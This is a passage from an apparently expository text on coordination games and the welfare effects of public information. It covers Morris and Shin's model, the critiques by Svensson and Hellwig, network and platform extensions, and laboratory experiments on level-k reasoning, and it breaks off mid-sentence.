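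Ui and Yoshizawa observe that players behave as if they were jointly maximising a single function, which helps to explain the contrast. When all distance from the average counts, that function is the average payoff. Colombo and colleagues point out that a 2023 paper by Hébert and La'O relies on the same property. In that paper, players use their information efficiently and also collect the right amount of it, provided that one player's information does not change the cost of another's and that players do not learn directly from each other's actions.

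Spillovers in the investment game give a third value of r*. Average profit falls by (1 − 2s)/2 for each unit of volatility and by 1/2 for each unit of dispersion, so r* = 2s, twice the players' own coordination motive. The table sets r to 0.25 and both precisions to 1 in all three games, so players always put a weight of about 0.57 on the public signal.

| Game with r = 0.25 | r* | Efficient relative weight on y | Verdict on the weight of 0.57 |
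|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance from the average | 0 | 0.50 | Too high |
| All distance from the average | 0.25 | 0.57 | Efficient |
| Investment spillovers | 0.50 | 0.67 | Too low |

(With spillovers, the planner would also scale the whole response up by half, because the first best is 1.5θ.) Investors use public news to coordinate, but too little, because each ignores how her investment raises others' returns. Angeletos and Pavan show how a small change to the payoff reverses this conclusion. Suppose each investor also receives (θ − R)ā, where R is the private return (1 − s)θ + sā. No investor can influence this term, so behaviour stays the same. But the term cancels the spillovers for the group as a whole, and r* falls to zero, as in Morris and Shin's game.

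Even when misalignment is a real loss, whether r* = r depends on how one measures misalignment. In *Socially Optimal Coordination*, a player's penalty grows with the average of her squared distances from the other players, instead of her distance from the average action. If this penalty has three times the weight of the distance from θ, r = 0.75. If society counts the penalty in full, r* is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the efficient weight on the public signal is 0.875. A player who moves closer to the others also reduces their penalties, but she ignores this benefit and so coordinates too little. If society gives the penalty half its private weight, r* is 0.75 and the equilibrium weight on the public signal is efficient.

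Keynes thought professional investors' efforts to outguess each other were largely wasted. Morris and Shin's payoff assumes this, and Angeletos and Pavan consider it an open question how a full model of financial markets would justify the assumption. They also warn against concluding that any coordination motive arising from a market imperfection is wasteful. In many models of the business cycle, firms with some market power want to keep their prices close to other firms' prices. Price differences that reflect only noise also hurt everyone, in ways no single firm considers. This raises the social loss from dispersion and hence r*. If such an effect added 1 to the loss from each unit of dispersion in the running example, r* would be 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, again above the players' own 0.75.

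The same caution applies to Paul Krugman's 2001 remark that firms were starting to copy the "hair-trigger behavior of financial investors" when deciding on equipment and software. Morris and Shin interpret this as a rise in r that is rational for each firm but socially inefficient. The rise is inefficient if r* is zero. But if firms responded more to each other because their investments had become more useful to each other, r* would also have risen. In the spillover model, it would have risen by twice as much as r.

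In networks, a single comparison of r with r* is not enough, because whether a player gives public information too much weight depends on her position. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* shows that the efficient rule is the equilibrium of a beauty contest on a modified network, in which the links reflect social instead of private motives. In one example, Bob's centrality, a measure of how strongly the network ties his action to those of others, is about 10.26 in the actual network but 9.35 in the modified one, so he overreacts to public information by society's standard. In the model of *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), each platform user has a private ideal action and also loses from being out of line with others. Linking all users to each other can leave them worse off than a sparser network would, even though the planner counts the loss from being out of line in full.

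### Splitting the loss in the running example

The planner who minimises squared distance from θ can now divide her loss between the shared bias and the use of signals. In equilibrium, each player chooses

a = 0.8y + 0.2x − 0.8

Her distance from θ is therefore 0.8 times the public error, plus 0.2 times her private error, minus 0.8. Both errors average zero and have a variance of 1, and they are independent, so the expected squared distance is

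0.8² + 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.04 = 1.32

The first 0.64 is the loss from bias, and the other two terms, which total 0.68, are the loss from noise. The two figures of 0.64 are equal by coincidence. With m = 0.1, the loss from bias would be 0.16 and the loss from noise would still be 0.68. For this planner, r* is zero, so the best weight on the public signal is 0.5, which would leave a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

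| Source | Loss | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 0.64 | 48% |
| Noise that would remain under the best use of the signals | 0.50 | 38% |
| Overreaction to the public signal | 0.18 | 14% |
| Total | 1.32 | 100% |

These are averages over many rounds, and the loss in a single round can be quite different. In the earlier examples, the loss is 0.04, from dispersion alone, when the public signal is 11, and 1.6² + 0.04 = 2.60 when it is 9, which again gives a mean of 1.32. Because errors are squared, the bias does more harm when the signal is low than good when it is high.

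The bias matters more as coordination grows stronger. If m stays at 0.2, the loss from the bias is 0.16 and the loss from overreaction is about 0.06 at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, these losses are 4.00 and 0.33. The loss from the bias grows without limit as r approaches 1. The loss from overreaction can never exceed 0.50 here, because players who ignored their private signals altogether would lose only the variance of the public signal, which is 1.

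A planner who adds up the players' payoffs divides the loss differently. To put all planners' losses on the same scale, the next table multiplies squared distances from θ by 1 − r = 0.25, their weight in the payoffs. It leaves out the private cost at the first best and any amounts that no choice of actions could change.

| How the planner counts losses | Bias | Unavoidable noise | Overreaction | Total |
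|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only distance from θ | 0.16 | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| Players' payoffs, with a low target | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Players' payoffs, with a real private cost | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Players' payoffs, with a wish to undercut | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 |

Players behave the same way in all four rows. With a low target or a real private cost, the planner has no reason to change the level of investment or the players' use of their signals. If players want to undercut each other, she would raise everyone's action by 0.8 and leave the weights on the signals unchanged. Only a planner who cares solely about distance from θ would want to change both.

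## Whether more public information raises welfare

In the running example, noise causes a loss of 0.68 per player when both signals have a precision of 1 and the planner cares only about distance from θ. A more precise public signal reduces this loss. But if the public signal starts out very imprecise, improving it can make the loss larger, because players give it more weight and the error they share then contributes more.

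### The condition for harm

Morris and Shin derive the condition from the equilibrium weights. The steps below omit the shared bias, and w denotes the weight on the public signal, α/[α + β(1 − r)].

1. The expected squared distance from θ is volatility plus dispersion, or w²/α + (1 − w)²/β.
2. Substituting the equilibrium weights gives the expected loss, L = [α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]².
3. When α rises, L changes at the rate [β(2r − 1)(1 − r) − α]/[α + β(1 − r)]³.
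4. The denominator is positive, so a more precise public signal raises the loss whenever α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The condition can hold only if r is above one half. With r = 0.75 and β = 1, it holds for α below 1/8. The last column of the table shows the loss if players used plain forecasts of θ instead.

| α | Weight on y | Volatility | Dispersion | Loss L | Loss with plain forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
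| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

At α = 1/8, the public signal has eight times the noise variance of a private one. A forecaster would give it a weight of one ninth, but players give it one third. The public signal lowers the dispersion of their actions by 0.56, but its error raises volatility by 0.89.

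Better private information always lowers the loss. If β rises from 1 to 2 while α stays at 1, the loss falls from 0.68 to 0.50. But better private information makes public information more likely to do harm. With β = 16, players who see no public signal lose 0.0625 each, and a public signal of precision 1 raises this to 0.08. If players have no private information, they all play y and lose 1/α, so a more precise public signal always helps them.

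Because the loss first rises with α and then falls, a central bank that can choose any precision up to some maximum should choose either the maximum or zero. In the running example, it should stay silent if it cannot achieve a precision of at least 0.5. Morris and Shin connect this to statistical agencies' decisions. Australia, for instance, moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

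### How imprecise the signal must be

The result attracted attention as an argument against openness, and *The Economist* reported it in 2004 under the headline "It's not always good to talk". Svensson (2006), in *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, accepts the algebra but argues that it supports openness.

Svensson first considers small improvements in the public signal. The bound (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never above 1/8, so a small improvement can do harm only if the public signal has more than eight times the noise variance of a single player's private signal. This threshold is lowest at r = 0.75, the value in the running example, and rises to 10⅔ times at r = 5/8 or 7/8. Svensson considers such a noisy signal very unlikely from a central bank, which spends far more on analysing the economy than any private firm does. He cites Christina and David Romer's finding that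 the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than those of private forecasters.

He then compares having a public signal with having none. Without one, the loss is 1/β. Setting L equal to 1/β gives α = β(2r − 1), the precision at which players are as well off with the signal as without it. This threshold is below β for any r below 1, so a public signal as precise as a private one is always better than none. Having no public signal is also an unrealistic alternative, since some public information always exists. If players in the running example already had public information of precision 1/16, its precision would only have to rise above about 0.22 to leave them better off, instead of the 0.5 required when they start with none.

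Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accept these conclusions in their published reply but note that the hurdle β(2r − 1) is high when r is close to 1. The table sets β = 1 and also gives the largest loss that any public signal can cause, 1/[4r(1 − r)β].

| r | Small improvements do harm below α = | Worse than no signal below α = | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
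| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.98 | about 25 |

As r approaches 1, small improvements in the public signal do harm over a narrower range, but the possible damage grows. At r = 0.99, players put about half their weight on a public signal with 100 times the noise variance of a private one, and their loss is 25 times what it would be without the public signal. Svensson's factor of eight therefore shows that harm requires a very poor signal, but not that the harm would be small. As Morris, Shin and Tong say, whether a particular announcement is precise enough to publish is an empirical question that depends on the context.

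### Signals that share an error

So far, the errors in public and private signals have been independent. Morris, Shin and Tong argue that this assumption is wrong when a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold. A central bank looks to markets for information about the economy, but the more it shapes market beliefs, the more markets reflect its own opinions back to it.

An example with two players and r = 0.5 illustrates the problem. Player i sees x = θ + ½z + ½εᵢ, where z is an error that both players share. The bank observes two signals, θ + ωz and θ + ε꜀, where ω is the weight on the shared error. All the error terms are independent with variance 1. The bank can publish its best estimate of θ, which weights the two signals by their precision, or it can publish only the second signal, which is noisier than the best estimate but free of the shared error.

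The equilibrium under the first policy follows in four steps.

1. The error in the best estimate has variance V = ω²/(1 + ω²), and its covariance with a private error is C = ω/[2(1 + ω²)]. Private errors have a variance of ½ and a covariance of ¼ with each other.
2. The weight on x is (V − C)/(½ + V − 2C) in a player's forecast of θ, and (¼ + V − 2C)/(½ + V − 2C) in her forecast of the other player's private signal.
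3. Let both players put weight k on their private signals and 1 − k on the public one. A player's best response gives half its weight to each forecast, and solving for k gives k = (V − C)/(¾ + V − 2C) = 2ω(2ω − 1)/(7ω² − 4ω + 3).
4. The expected squared distance from θ is k²/2 + (1 − k)²V + 2k(1 − k)C.

For the second policy, V = 1 and C = 0. The last column of the table gives the loss of a lone forecaster, who sees the same signals but cares only about θ.

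| What the bank publishes | k | Players' loss | Lone forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best estimate, ω = ½ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Best estimate, ω = 1 | 0.33 | 0.389 | 0.375 |
| Only the signal without the shared error | 0.57 | 0.347 | 0.333 |

For every ω above about 0.81, players are better off if the bank discards one of its signals.

Svensson replies that ω = ½ is the sensible benchmark, because the shared error would then affect the bank as much as it affects the players. This would happen, for example, if the bank averaged private signals it had collected. Publishing the best estimate is then better, with a loss of 0.20 instead of 0.347. Players ignore their private signals because each is only a noisier version of information the bank has already used.

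The example has another weakness. The last column shows that when ω = 1, the lone forecaster also does worse with the best estimate, by almost the same amount as the players. She already has a signal that contains z, so a second signal containing z helps her less than an independent one would. The example shows that a bank should consider what its audience already knows, but this has little to do with coordination. Publishing either signal is also better than publishing nothing, since the loss from the best estimate never exceeds about 0.42.

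### What central banks disclose

Woodford (2009), in *Comment on "Interest Rate Signals and Central Bank Transparency"*, doubts that the theory applies to the decisions central banks face. Debates about openness are mostly about how much a bank should reveal about how it makes decisions, and rarely about whether to publish economic statistics. Outsiders have little private information about how the bank makes decisions, so a public explanation cannot distract them from better sources. Woodford is more concerned about whether the public will understand the explanation and whether having to give one will distort the bank's decisions.

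The paper Woodford discusses, by Gosselin, Lotz and Wyplosz, contains a stronger argument against full openness. In their model there are several fundamentals, and the bank can always do at least as well by publishing one well-chosen summary of its information as by publishing everything. But to choose the summary, it must know how precise private information is, and if it is wrong about that, it can do worse than by publishing everything. Woodford suggests that a bank aware of its own uncertainty might therefore prefer to reveal more.

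### When misalignment is a real loss

Morris and Shin's planner does not care whether players are close to each other. If she counts all distance from the average as a loss, as in the game where r* = r, the expected loss becomes

(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)]

The planner's loss always falls as public precision α rises. The players behave exactly as before, but the planner now values the fall in dispersion more highly. In the running example, her loss is 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.20 at α = 0, 1/8, 1/2 and 1, and an extra unit of public precision lowers it four times as much as an extra unit of private precision.

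Angeletos and Pavan explain the contrast by separating two effects of a better public signal. It makes forecasts of θ more accurate and players' forecast errors more similar, which they call changes in *accuracy* and *commonality*. When α rises from 0 to 1/8 in Morris and Shin's game, the gain in accuracy alone would multiply the loss by 0.89, but the rise in commonality multiplies it by 1.5, so the loss ends up 1.33 times as large. If all distance from the average counts toward the loss, greater accuracy and greater commonality both reduce it.

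Overreaction to public information is not enough to make a more precise public signal harmful. A general result in *Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (Hellwig, 2005) implies that, if the efficiency gap is constant, harm is possible only when r* is below 2r − 1. The paper also shows that private information can do harm only when r* is above (1 + r)/2. For r = 0.75, these limits are 0.5 and 0.875.

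| Optimal degree of coordination, r = 0.75 | More precise public signal | More precise private signals |
|---|---|---|
| r* below 0.5 | Can do harm | Always help |
| r* from 0.5 to 0.875 | Always helps | Always help |
| r* above 0.875 | Always helps | Can do harm |

For instance, if r* is 0.6, players give the public signal too much weight, but a small improvement in its precision still benefits them at every α.

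*Characterizing Social Value of Information* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) extends the classification to all symmetric games with quadratic payoffs and normally distributed signals. These games fall into eight types, ranging from those in which all information raises welfare to those in which all information lowers it. Morris and Shin's game belongs to a type in which only public information can lower welfare and complete information is still best.

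A game's type can depend on seemingly minor details. When two firms selling the same product choose how much to produce, more precise information always raises expected profits. With three firms, more precise public information can lower them, and with four or more, more precise private information can too. In a game where people contribute to a public good, more precise information always raises welfare if they are uncertain about how productive contributions are, and always lowers it if they are uncertain about the cost. Ui and Yoshizawa also correct errors in Angeletos and Pavan's proofs about large markets. Contrary to those proofs, more precise private information can reduce total profits whether firms compete on quantity or price.

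### Disclosure when price differences are costly

Hellwig studies a full economic model in which r* is high. Many firms sell similar but not identical products and set their prices before they know the money supply, which corresponds to θ. Each firm sees a private signal of the money supply, and all firms see a public one. Firms want to price close to the average because a firm that charges more loses customers.

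If prices differ only because of noise in private signals, buyers switch to whichever products happen to be cheap, and the economy produces too much of some goods and too little of others. The easier it is to substitute one product for another, the greater the waste. Let e be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers react to differences in price. The loss from noise is then proportional to

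[α + e(1 − r)β]/[α + (1 − r)β]²

where α includes what firms already know from last period's money supply. Morris and Shin's formula has 1 − r in place of e. Since e is above 1, the loss falls with α at every precision.

In this model, r = 0.75 if e = 7 and the labour a firm needs rises with the square of its output. With β = 1, the expression falls from 13.3 at α = 1/8 to 4 at α = 1/2 and 1.76 at α = 1. Output can still become more volatile when α rises from a low level, so an observer who looked only at volatility might conclude that the announcements were doing harm, even though the fall in price dispersion brought a larger benefit.

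Private information can be harmful here. With α = 1 and e = 7, the expression is 1 if firms have no private signals and 1.76 if β = 1, and it peaks at about 2.04 when β is about 2.9. The economy is better off with private signals than without them only if their precision, β, exceeds 20. A firm that relies on its private signal makes the average price harder for others to predict, and it ignores this effect. The optimal degree of coordination in the example is about 0.96, so firms give public information too little weight.

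Hellwig notes that Morris and Shin's result can reappear if one judges the same economy by a standard loss function that depends only on inflation and output, which leaves out the welfare loss from price dispersion. For economies like this one, Hellwig's result is better grounded because Hellwig derives the welfare loss from households' consumption and work, whereas Morris and Shin assume that closeness to others' actions has no social value.

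### What a constant bias changes

The shared bias lowers the average action by m/(1 − r) however precise the signals are, so disclosure does not change the expected action. The expected squared distance from θ is

[m/(1 − r)]² + [α + β(1 − r)²]/[α + β(1 − r)]²

In the running example, the bias adds 0.64 to the loss at every α, and raising α still does harm exactly when α is below 1/8. Even a perfect public signal would leave a loss of 0.64. If the bias comes from a private cost or a wish to undercut others, an authority therefore cannot raise investment by publishing better forecasts.

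The result changes if the shortfall comes from each player's belief that everyone else's private signals are too low by ξ. That shortfall, rβξ/[α + β(1 − r)], shrinks as the public signal becomes more precise. The table compares the two kinds of bias for θ = 10, r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| α | Average action, m = 0.2 | Loss, m = 0.2 | Average action, ξ = 1 | Loss, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 1.64 | 7.0 | 10.00 |
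| 1/8 | 9.2 | 1.97 | 8.0 | 5.33 |
| 1/2 | 9.2 | 1.64 | 9.0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 1.32 | 9.4 | 1.04 |

With this much pessimism, even the imprecise signal at α = 1/8 is valuable. If ξ were only 0.1, the shortfall would matter little, and the loss would again rise between α = 0 and α = 1/8.

Any constant efficiency gap likewise adds a fixed loss and does not change the value of information. In Hellwig's model, firms charge too much because they have market power, but the mark-up is constant, so it enters household welfare as a separate fixed term and does not affect the case for disclosure.

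### When the gap moves with the economy

Information can reduce welfare if the gap narrows when investment is high and widens when it is low. This can happen in Angeletos and Pavan's example with two fundamentals, where the social return to investment includes only a share 1 − λ of θ₂. The table again assumes that θ₁ = 10 and that a slump (θ₂ = −2) and a boom (θ₂ = 2) are equally likely.

| | Slump | Boom | Average squared distance from first best |
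|---|---|---|---|
| First best, λ = 0.6 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Investment if nobody knows θ₂ | 10 | 10 | 0.64 |
| Investment if everybody knows θ₂ | 8 | 12 | 1.44 |

Players who learn θ₂ adjust investment in the right direction but much too far, by 1 for each unit of θ₂ when the first best changes by only 0.4. Information about θ₂ does harm whenever players respond to it more than twice as strongly as the planner would like, which happens when λ is above one half. At λ = 0.4, by contrast, the first best would be 8.8 in a slump and 11.2 in a boom, and learning θ₂ would reduce the average squared distance between investment and the first best from 1.44 to 0.64.

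In this example, it doesn't matter whether players learn about θ₂ from public or private signals. More accurate information about θ₁ always helps, because players respond to θ₁ exactly as they should. Angeletos and Pavan prove that the same dividing line applies whenever r = r*. In their terms, welfare rises with accuracy if the gap changes by more than −½ per unit of equilibrium action, and falls if it changes by less than −½. (Corollary 6(i) in the 2006 working paper has "decreases" in both cases, but the first should be "increases", in line with part (iii).) With investment spillovers, the gap grows with investment, so better public information always helps.

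Central banks may need to consider what kind of news they publish. If recessions come mainly from changes in firms' mark-ups, information that helps firms predict those changes could make investment swing further from its best level. Angeletos and Pavan see this as a possible case for "constructive ambiguity". They suspect that Hellwig's result would not hold if mark-ups varied over the business cycle, but they don't settle the question.

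### When private information is costly

People who receive better public information may put less effort into finding things out for themselves, which Morris and Shin mention as a further danger of disclosure. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) shows that this crowding out can make a harmful disclosure beneficial, because players save the effort of acquiring private information, or make a beneficial one harmful, because they know less.

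Both effects appear in Morris and Shin's game if each player buys private precision at a fixed price per unit. The last unit she buys reduces her expected loss by (1 − r)²/[α + β(1 − r)]², which must equal the price. The sum α + β(1 − r) therefore stays constant, and each extra unit of public precision reduces the private precision each player buys by 1/(1 − r) units. With r = 0.75 and a price of 0.04, players choose β = 1 when α = 1.

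| | α = 1 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private precision that players buy | 1 | 0.6 |
| Expected squared distance from θ | 0.68 | 0.728 |
| Its cost in payoffs, at a weight of 0.25 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Spending on private information | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| Total loss | 0.210 | 0.206 |

If β had stayed at 1, the better public signal would have lowered the squared distance to about 0.64. Crowding out raises it to 0.728, even though α is far above 1/8, the level below which harm was possible before. Svensson's factor of eight therefore does not rule out harm to a planner who cares only about distance from θ if players respond by learning less. A planner who also counts the players' spending on information still gains from disclosure.

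### Harm from a small, dense core

Public information always helps if everyone responds to the same average and the planner counts all players' distance from it as a loss. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, by Kota Murayama, shows that it need not help when players respond to particular people. In the model, each player's loss grows with her distance from θ and from each person she follows, and the planner adds up all these losses.

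In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, suppose Bob and Carol follow each other with a coordination motive of 0.95, and Ann follows Bob with a coordination motive of 0.2. Private signals have a precision of 1 and the public signal has a precision of 1/19. A forecaster would give the public signal a weight of 0.05, but Ann gives it about 0.15, and Bob and Carol each give it about 0.51.

| | Without public signal | With public signal |
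|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected squared distance from θ | 1 | 5.23 |
| Bob's expected squared distance from Carol | 2 | 0.47 |
| Bob's loss | 1.95 | 0.71 |
| Ann's loss | 1.20 | 1.61 |

Bob and Carol benefit because the public signal helps them stay close to each other, which is nearly all they care about. Ann wants to be close to both θ and Bob, but the signal moves Bob further from θ. In this three-person network, she can lose from public information only if private signals are more than about 4.2 times as precise as the public one.

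The group still gains, since Bob and Carol each gain 1.24 and Ann loses 0.41. If seven people like Ann each followed one of the pair, their combined loss would be 2.88, more than the 2.47 that Bob and Carol gain. Murayama proves that total welfare can fall only if some players both respond very strongly to the public signal and have many followers. It never falls if all players have the same total coordination motive, or if the two players in every pair care equally about being close to each other. A regulator would therefore need to know the network before concluding that disclosure does harm. Murayama notes that markets in which dealers trade directly with each other often have a dense core of this kind, whereas production networks tend to have hubs with few links between them.

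Even if introducing a public signal harms players, making an existing signal less precise may not help them. In some networks, players would be better off without the signal, but once they have it, they benefit from small increases in its precision. The same happens in Morris and Shin's game when α is between 1/8 and 1/2.

Ann's position also affects what she would tell the others. Suppose that she alone had the signal y and could either publish it or keep it to herself. She would gain 0.05 from a better forecast of θ if she kept it and lose 0.41 if she published it. She would therefore keep it secret, although publishing it would raise the group's total payoff by 2.06.

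*Platform-Induced Coordination* gives a different reason for withholding information. In its model, a social media platform decides which posts each user sees, and each post reveals information about both the state of the world and the person who wrote it. When readers learn that the author wants a very different action from theirs, they adjust towards that person and end up further from their own ideal actions. If such authors are a small minority, muting them can raise the users' total payoff, even though everyone then knows less about the state.

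This result disappears as the coordination motive goes to zero. It also depends on users not drawing conclusions from what the platform hides. They know how common each type of user is, but they do not try to work out how the platform selects their posts. In Murayama's networks, by contrast, players understand exactly what information everyone has, and public information can still leave them worse off.

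## How people play the game in experiments

The results on disclosure assume that players give the public signal its equilibrium weight. In laboratory experiments, people usually give it more weight than they would need to forecast θ alone, but less than the equilibrium weight. They also misjudge how precise signals are, and when the public signal is imprecise, this error can lead them to give it more than the equilibrium weight.

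### Signals of equal precision

In *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2010) ran a two-player version of Morris and Shin's game with 288 participants, mainly students in Strasbourg. In each round, a computer formed new pairs and drew a value of θ between 50 and 450 for each pair. Both partners saw the same public signal, and each also saw a private one. Each signal was drawn uniformly from within 10 of θ. Participants then chose an action and lost points for its squared distances from θ and from their partner's action. After each round they learned θ, their partner's action and their own payoff.

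Only the partner's action counts in the coordination penalty, so the equilibrium weights are the same as in a large group. The observed ranges in the table cover averages from different sets of sessions and, when r is above 0, from the first and second halves of each game.

| Coordination motive r | Equilibrium weight on the public signal | Observed average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
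| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.59 |
| 1 | 1 (the limit as r approaches 1) | 0.67 to 0.82 |

Participants weighted the two signals correctly when they only had to match θ, so their departure from equilibrium at higher values of r must come from how they thought about their partners. At r = 0.25, they did not behave significantly differently than they did without a coordination motive. At r = 0.5, they overreacted to the public signal by at most 0.09, about half of the predicted 0.17, and the weights did not move towards equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds. Those who had already played the game with r = 1 gave the public signal more weight at r = 0.5 than those who had not.

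At r = 1, pairs could have earned the maximum of 100 points by both playing the public signal. Participants who saw only a public signal averaged about 92 points, while those in other sessions who also saw private signals averaged about 77. This suggests that useless private information makes coordination harder. But the groups that started with only a public signal earned 88 when they later received both kinds, which was not significantly less than before.

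Cornand and Heinemann also asked participants to forecast their partner's forecast of θ. In the running example, a player who sees y = 12 and x = 9 should expect the others to forecast 11.25 on average. Participants put too little weight on the public signal in their answers, but this mistake explains only part of the gap between their actions and equilibrium.

### Limited reasoning

The rest of the gap may arise because people stop after a few steps of reasoning. Cornand and Heinemann define a *level-1* player as someone who plays her forecast of θ and ignores that the public signal is a better guide to other people's actions. A *level-2* player chooses the best response to level-1 players, a level-3 player the best response to level-2 players, and so on. The table shows the first levels in the running example.

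| Level | Weight on the private signal | Weight on the public signal | Action if y = 12 and x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 11.06 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 11.27 |
| Equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.80 | 11.40 |

The level-2 player expects the others to play 11.25 on average, so she chooses 0.25 × 10.5 + 0.75 × 11.25 = 11.06. That single step beyond the forecast covers more than half the distance to equilibrium.

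In the Strasbourg experiment, level 2 implies a weight on the public signal of 0.56 at r = 0.25 and 0.63 at r = 0.5. The average observed weights lie between those implied by level 1 and level 2. Cornand and Heinemann conclude that level 2 describes behaviour better than equilibrium does, though at r = 0.25 the two predictions differ by less than 0.01 and are hard to distinguish.

In *Level-k Reasoning in a Generalized Beauty Contest*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2011) looked at individuals as well as averages. Their 90 participants, mostly undergraduates in North Carolina, played in groups of four with values of r from 0.15 to 0.95. On average, the participants too gave the public signal less than its equilibrium weight. Shapiro and colleagues also counted how often a person's choices over five rounds were, on average, within 10 percentage points of the weight that some level of reasoning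 prescribes. With one public and one private signal, as in Morris and Shin's game, this share never reached 25 per cent.

The share was much higher in a game where both signals were public and participants had to match θ and half the average action, which is closer to the number-guessing contest. In that game, the share rose from 12 per cent at r = 0.15 to 86 per cent at r = 0.95. In most versions, the most common type was Shapiro and colleagues' level 1, which Cornand and Heinemann call level 2. Limited reasoning therefore predicts the average weight in Morris and Shin's game better than it predicts individual choices.

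### Signals of unequal precision

Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014) varied the precision of the public signal in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*. The 108 participants in Lyon played in groups of six, and in each round they forecast θ and then chose an action. Private signals always lay within 10 of θ, while the public signal lay within 5, 10 or 20 of it. The table compares the correct weights on the public signal with the observed ones.

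| Largest public error | Forecast: correct | Forecast: observed | r = 0.5: equilibrium | r = 0.5: observed | r = 0.85: equilibrium | r = 0.85: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

At every level of precision, participants put more weight on the public signal when the coordination motive was stronger, as the theory predicts. But they responded too little to precision, and this had a larger effect. Even participants with r = 0.85 gave a precise public signal less weight than a correct forecast requires, and they gave an imprecise one far more than its equilibrium weight.

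No number of reasoning steps from a correct forecast produces the weights in the first and last rows. If the steps start from participants' own mistaken forecasts, the actions match a level between 1 and 4 in most cases. Participants had to choose a point between their two signals, which may have exaggerated how badly they misjudged precision. If the correct weight is 0.09, careless choices can push the observed weight far above it but only slightly below.

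### Can public information still do harm?

In *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, Cornand and Heinemann (2015) recalculated the value of public information for players who reason in a few steps. The table shows the results of this calculation for the planner who cares only about squared distance from θ, with r = 0.75 and β = 1.

| Public precision α | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
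|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Cornand and Heinemann prove that at level 2 a more precise public signal always lowers the loss in this game, for any r below 1. It can raise the loss starting at level 3.

1. Set β = 1 and let α be close to zero. Players then give the public signal a weight of about cα, where c depends on their level.
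2. They rely less on their private signals, which lowers the loss by about 2cα.
3. The error in the public signal adds (cα)²/α = c²α.
4. The signal therefore does harm if c is above 2.

At level 1, c is 1. At level 2 it is 1 + r, which stays below 2. At level 3 it is 1 + r + r², which exceeds 2 when r is above about 0.62. In equilibrium it is 1/(1 − r), which exceeds 2 when r is above one half. Even at level 3, players are better off without the public signal only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one.

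People differ in how far they reason, so Cornand and Heinemann also estimate the mix of levels in their data and find that public information raises welfare for that mix. The result is sensitive to the mix, though, because players who reason further lose much more than the others gain. When α rises from 0 to 1/8 in the table, a level-2 player gains 0.06, while a player with equilibrium weights loses 0.33. The average gain would disappear if about 16 per cent of players used equilibrium weights and the rest used level-2 weights.

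The problem is larger in the Lyon experiment, where the worst public signal had four times the noise variance of a private one. A constant weight of 0.61 on such a signal makes the expected squared distance from θ about 1.6 times as large as if players used only their private signals, and a weight of 0.48, the average at r = 0.5, makes it about 1.2 times as large. When public signals were at least as precise as private ones, the average weights on them would reduce this expected squared distance to between 0.20 and 0.63 of its level without them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion, which Cornand and Heinemann also draw, that public information does not lower welfare at the levels of reasoning seen in experiments if it is more precise than private information.

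They note one exception, a model by James and Lawler in which a policy maker can act on the economy directly and each unit of her action replaces a unit of private action. Suppose she has a signal z and each player has a private signal x, both with a precision of 1. The best total response is 0.5z + 0.5x. If she keeps z secret and contributes 0.5z herself, the players contribute 0.5x and the total is the best response. If she publishes z, the coordination motive makes players put too little weight on x. With r = 0.75, the weight on x in the total falls to 0.31 at level 2 and 0.2 in equilibrium. Secrecy is better at every level above 1, however precise z is.

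Limited reasoning can also make *private* information harmful. This happens when a player's penalty depends on the average of her squared distances from the other players' actions and the planner counts that penalty in full. With r = 0.75 and α = 1, doubling private precision from 0.5 to 1 raises the loss of level-2 players from 0.27 to 0.29, because they rely too much on their private signals. In equilibrium, the same change lowers the loss from 0.24 to 0.23.

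### The effect on a shared bias

Limited reasoning also reduces the effect of a shared bias. If level-1 players subtract only their own m, each further level adds one of the rounds that multiply the bias. At level k, the shortfall is

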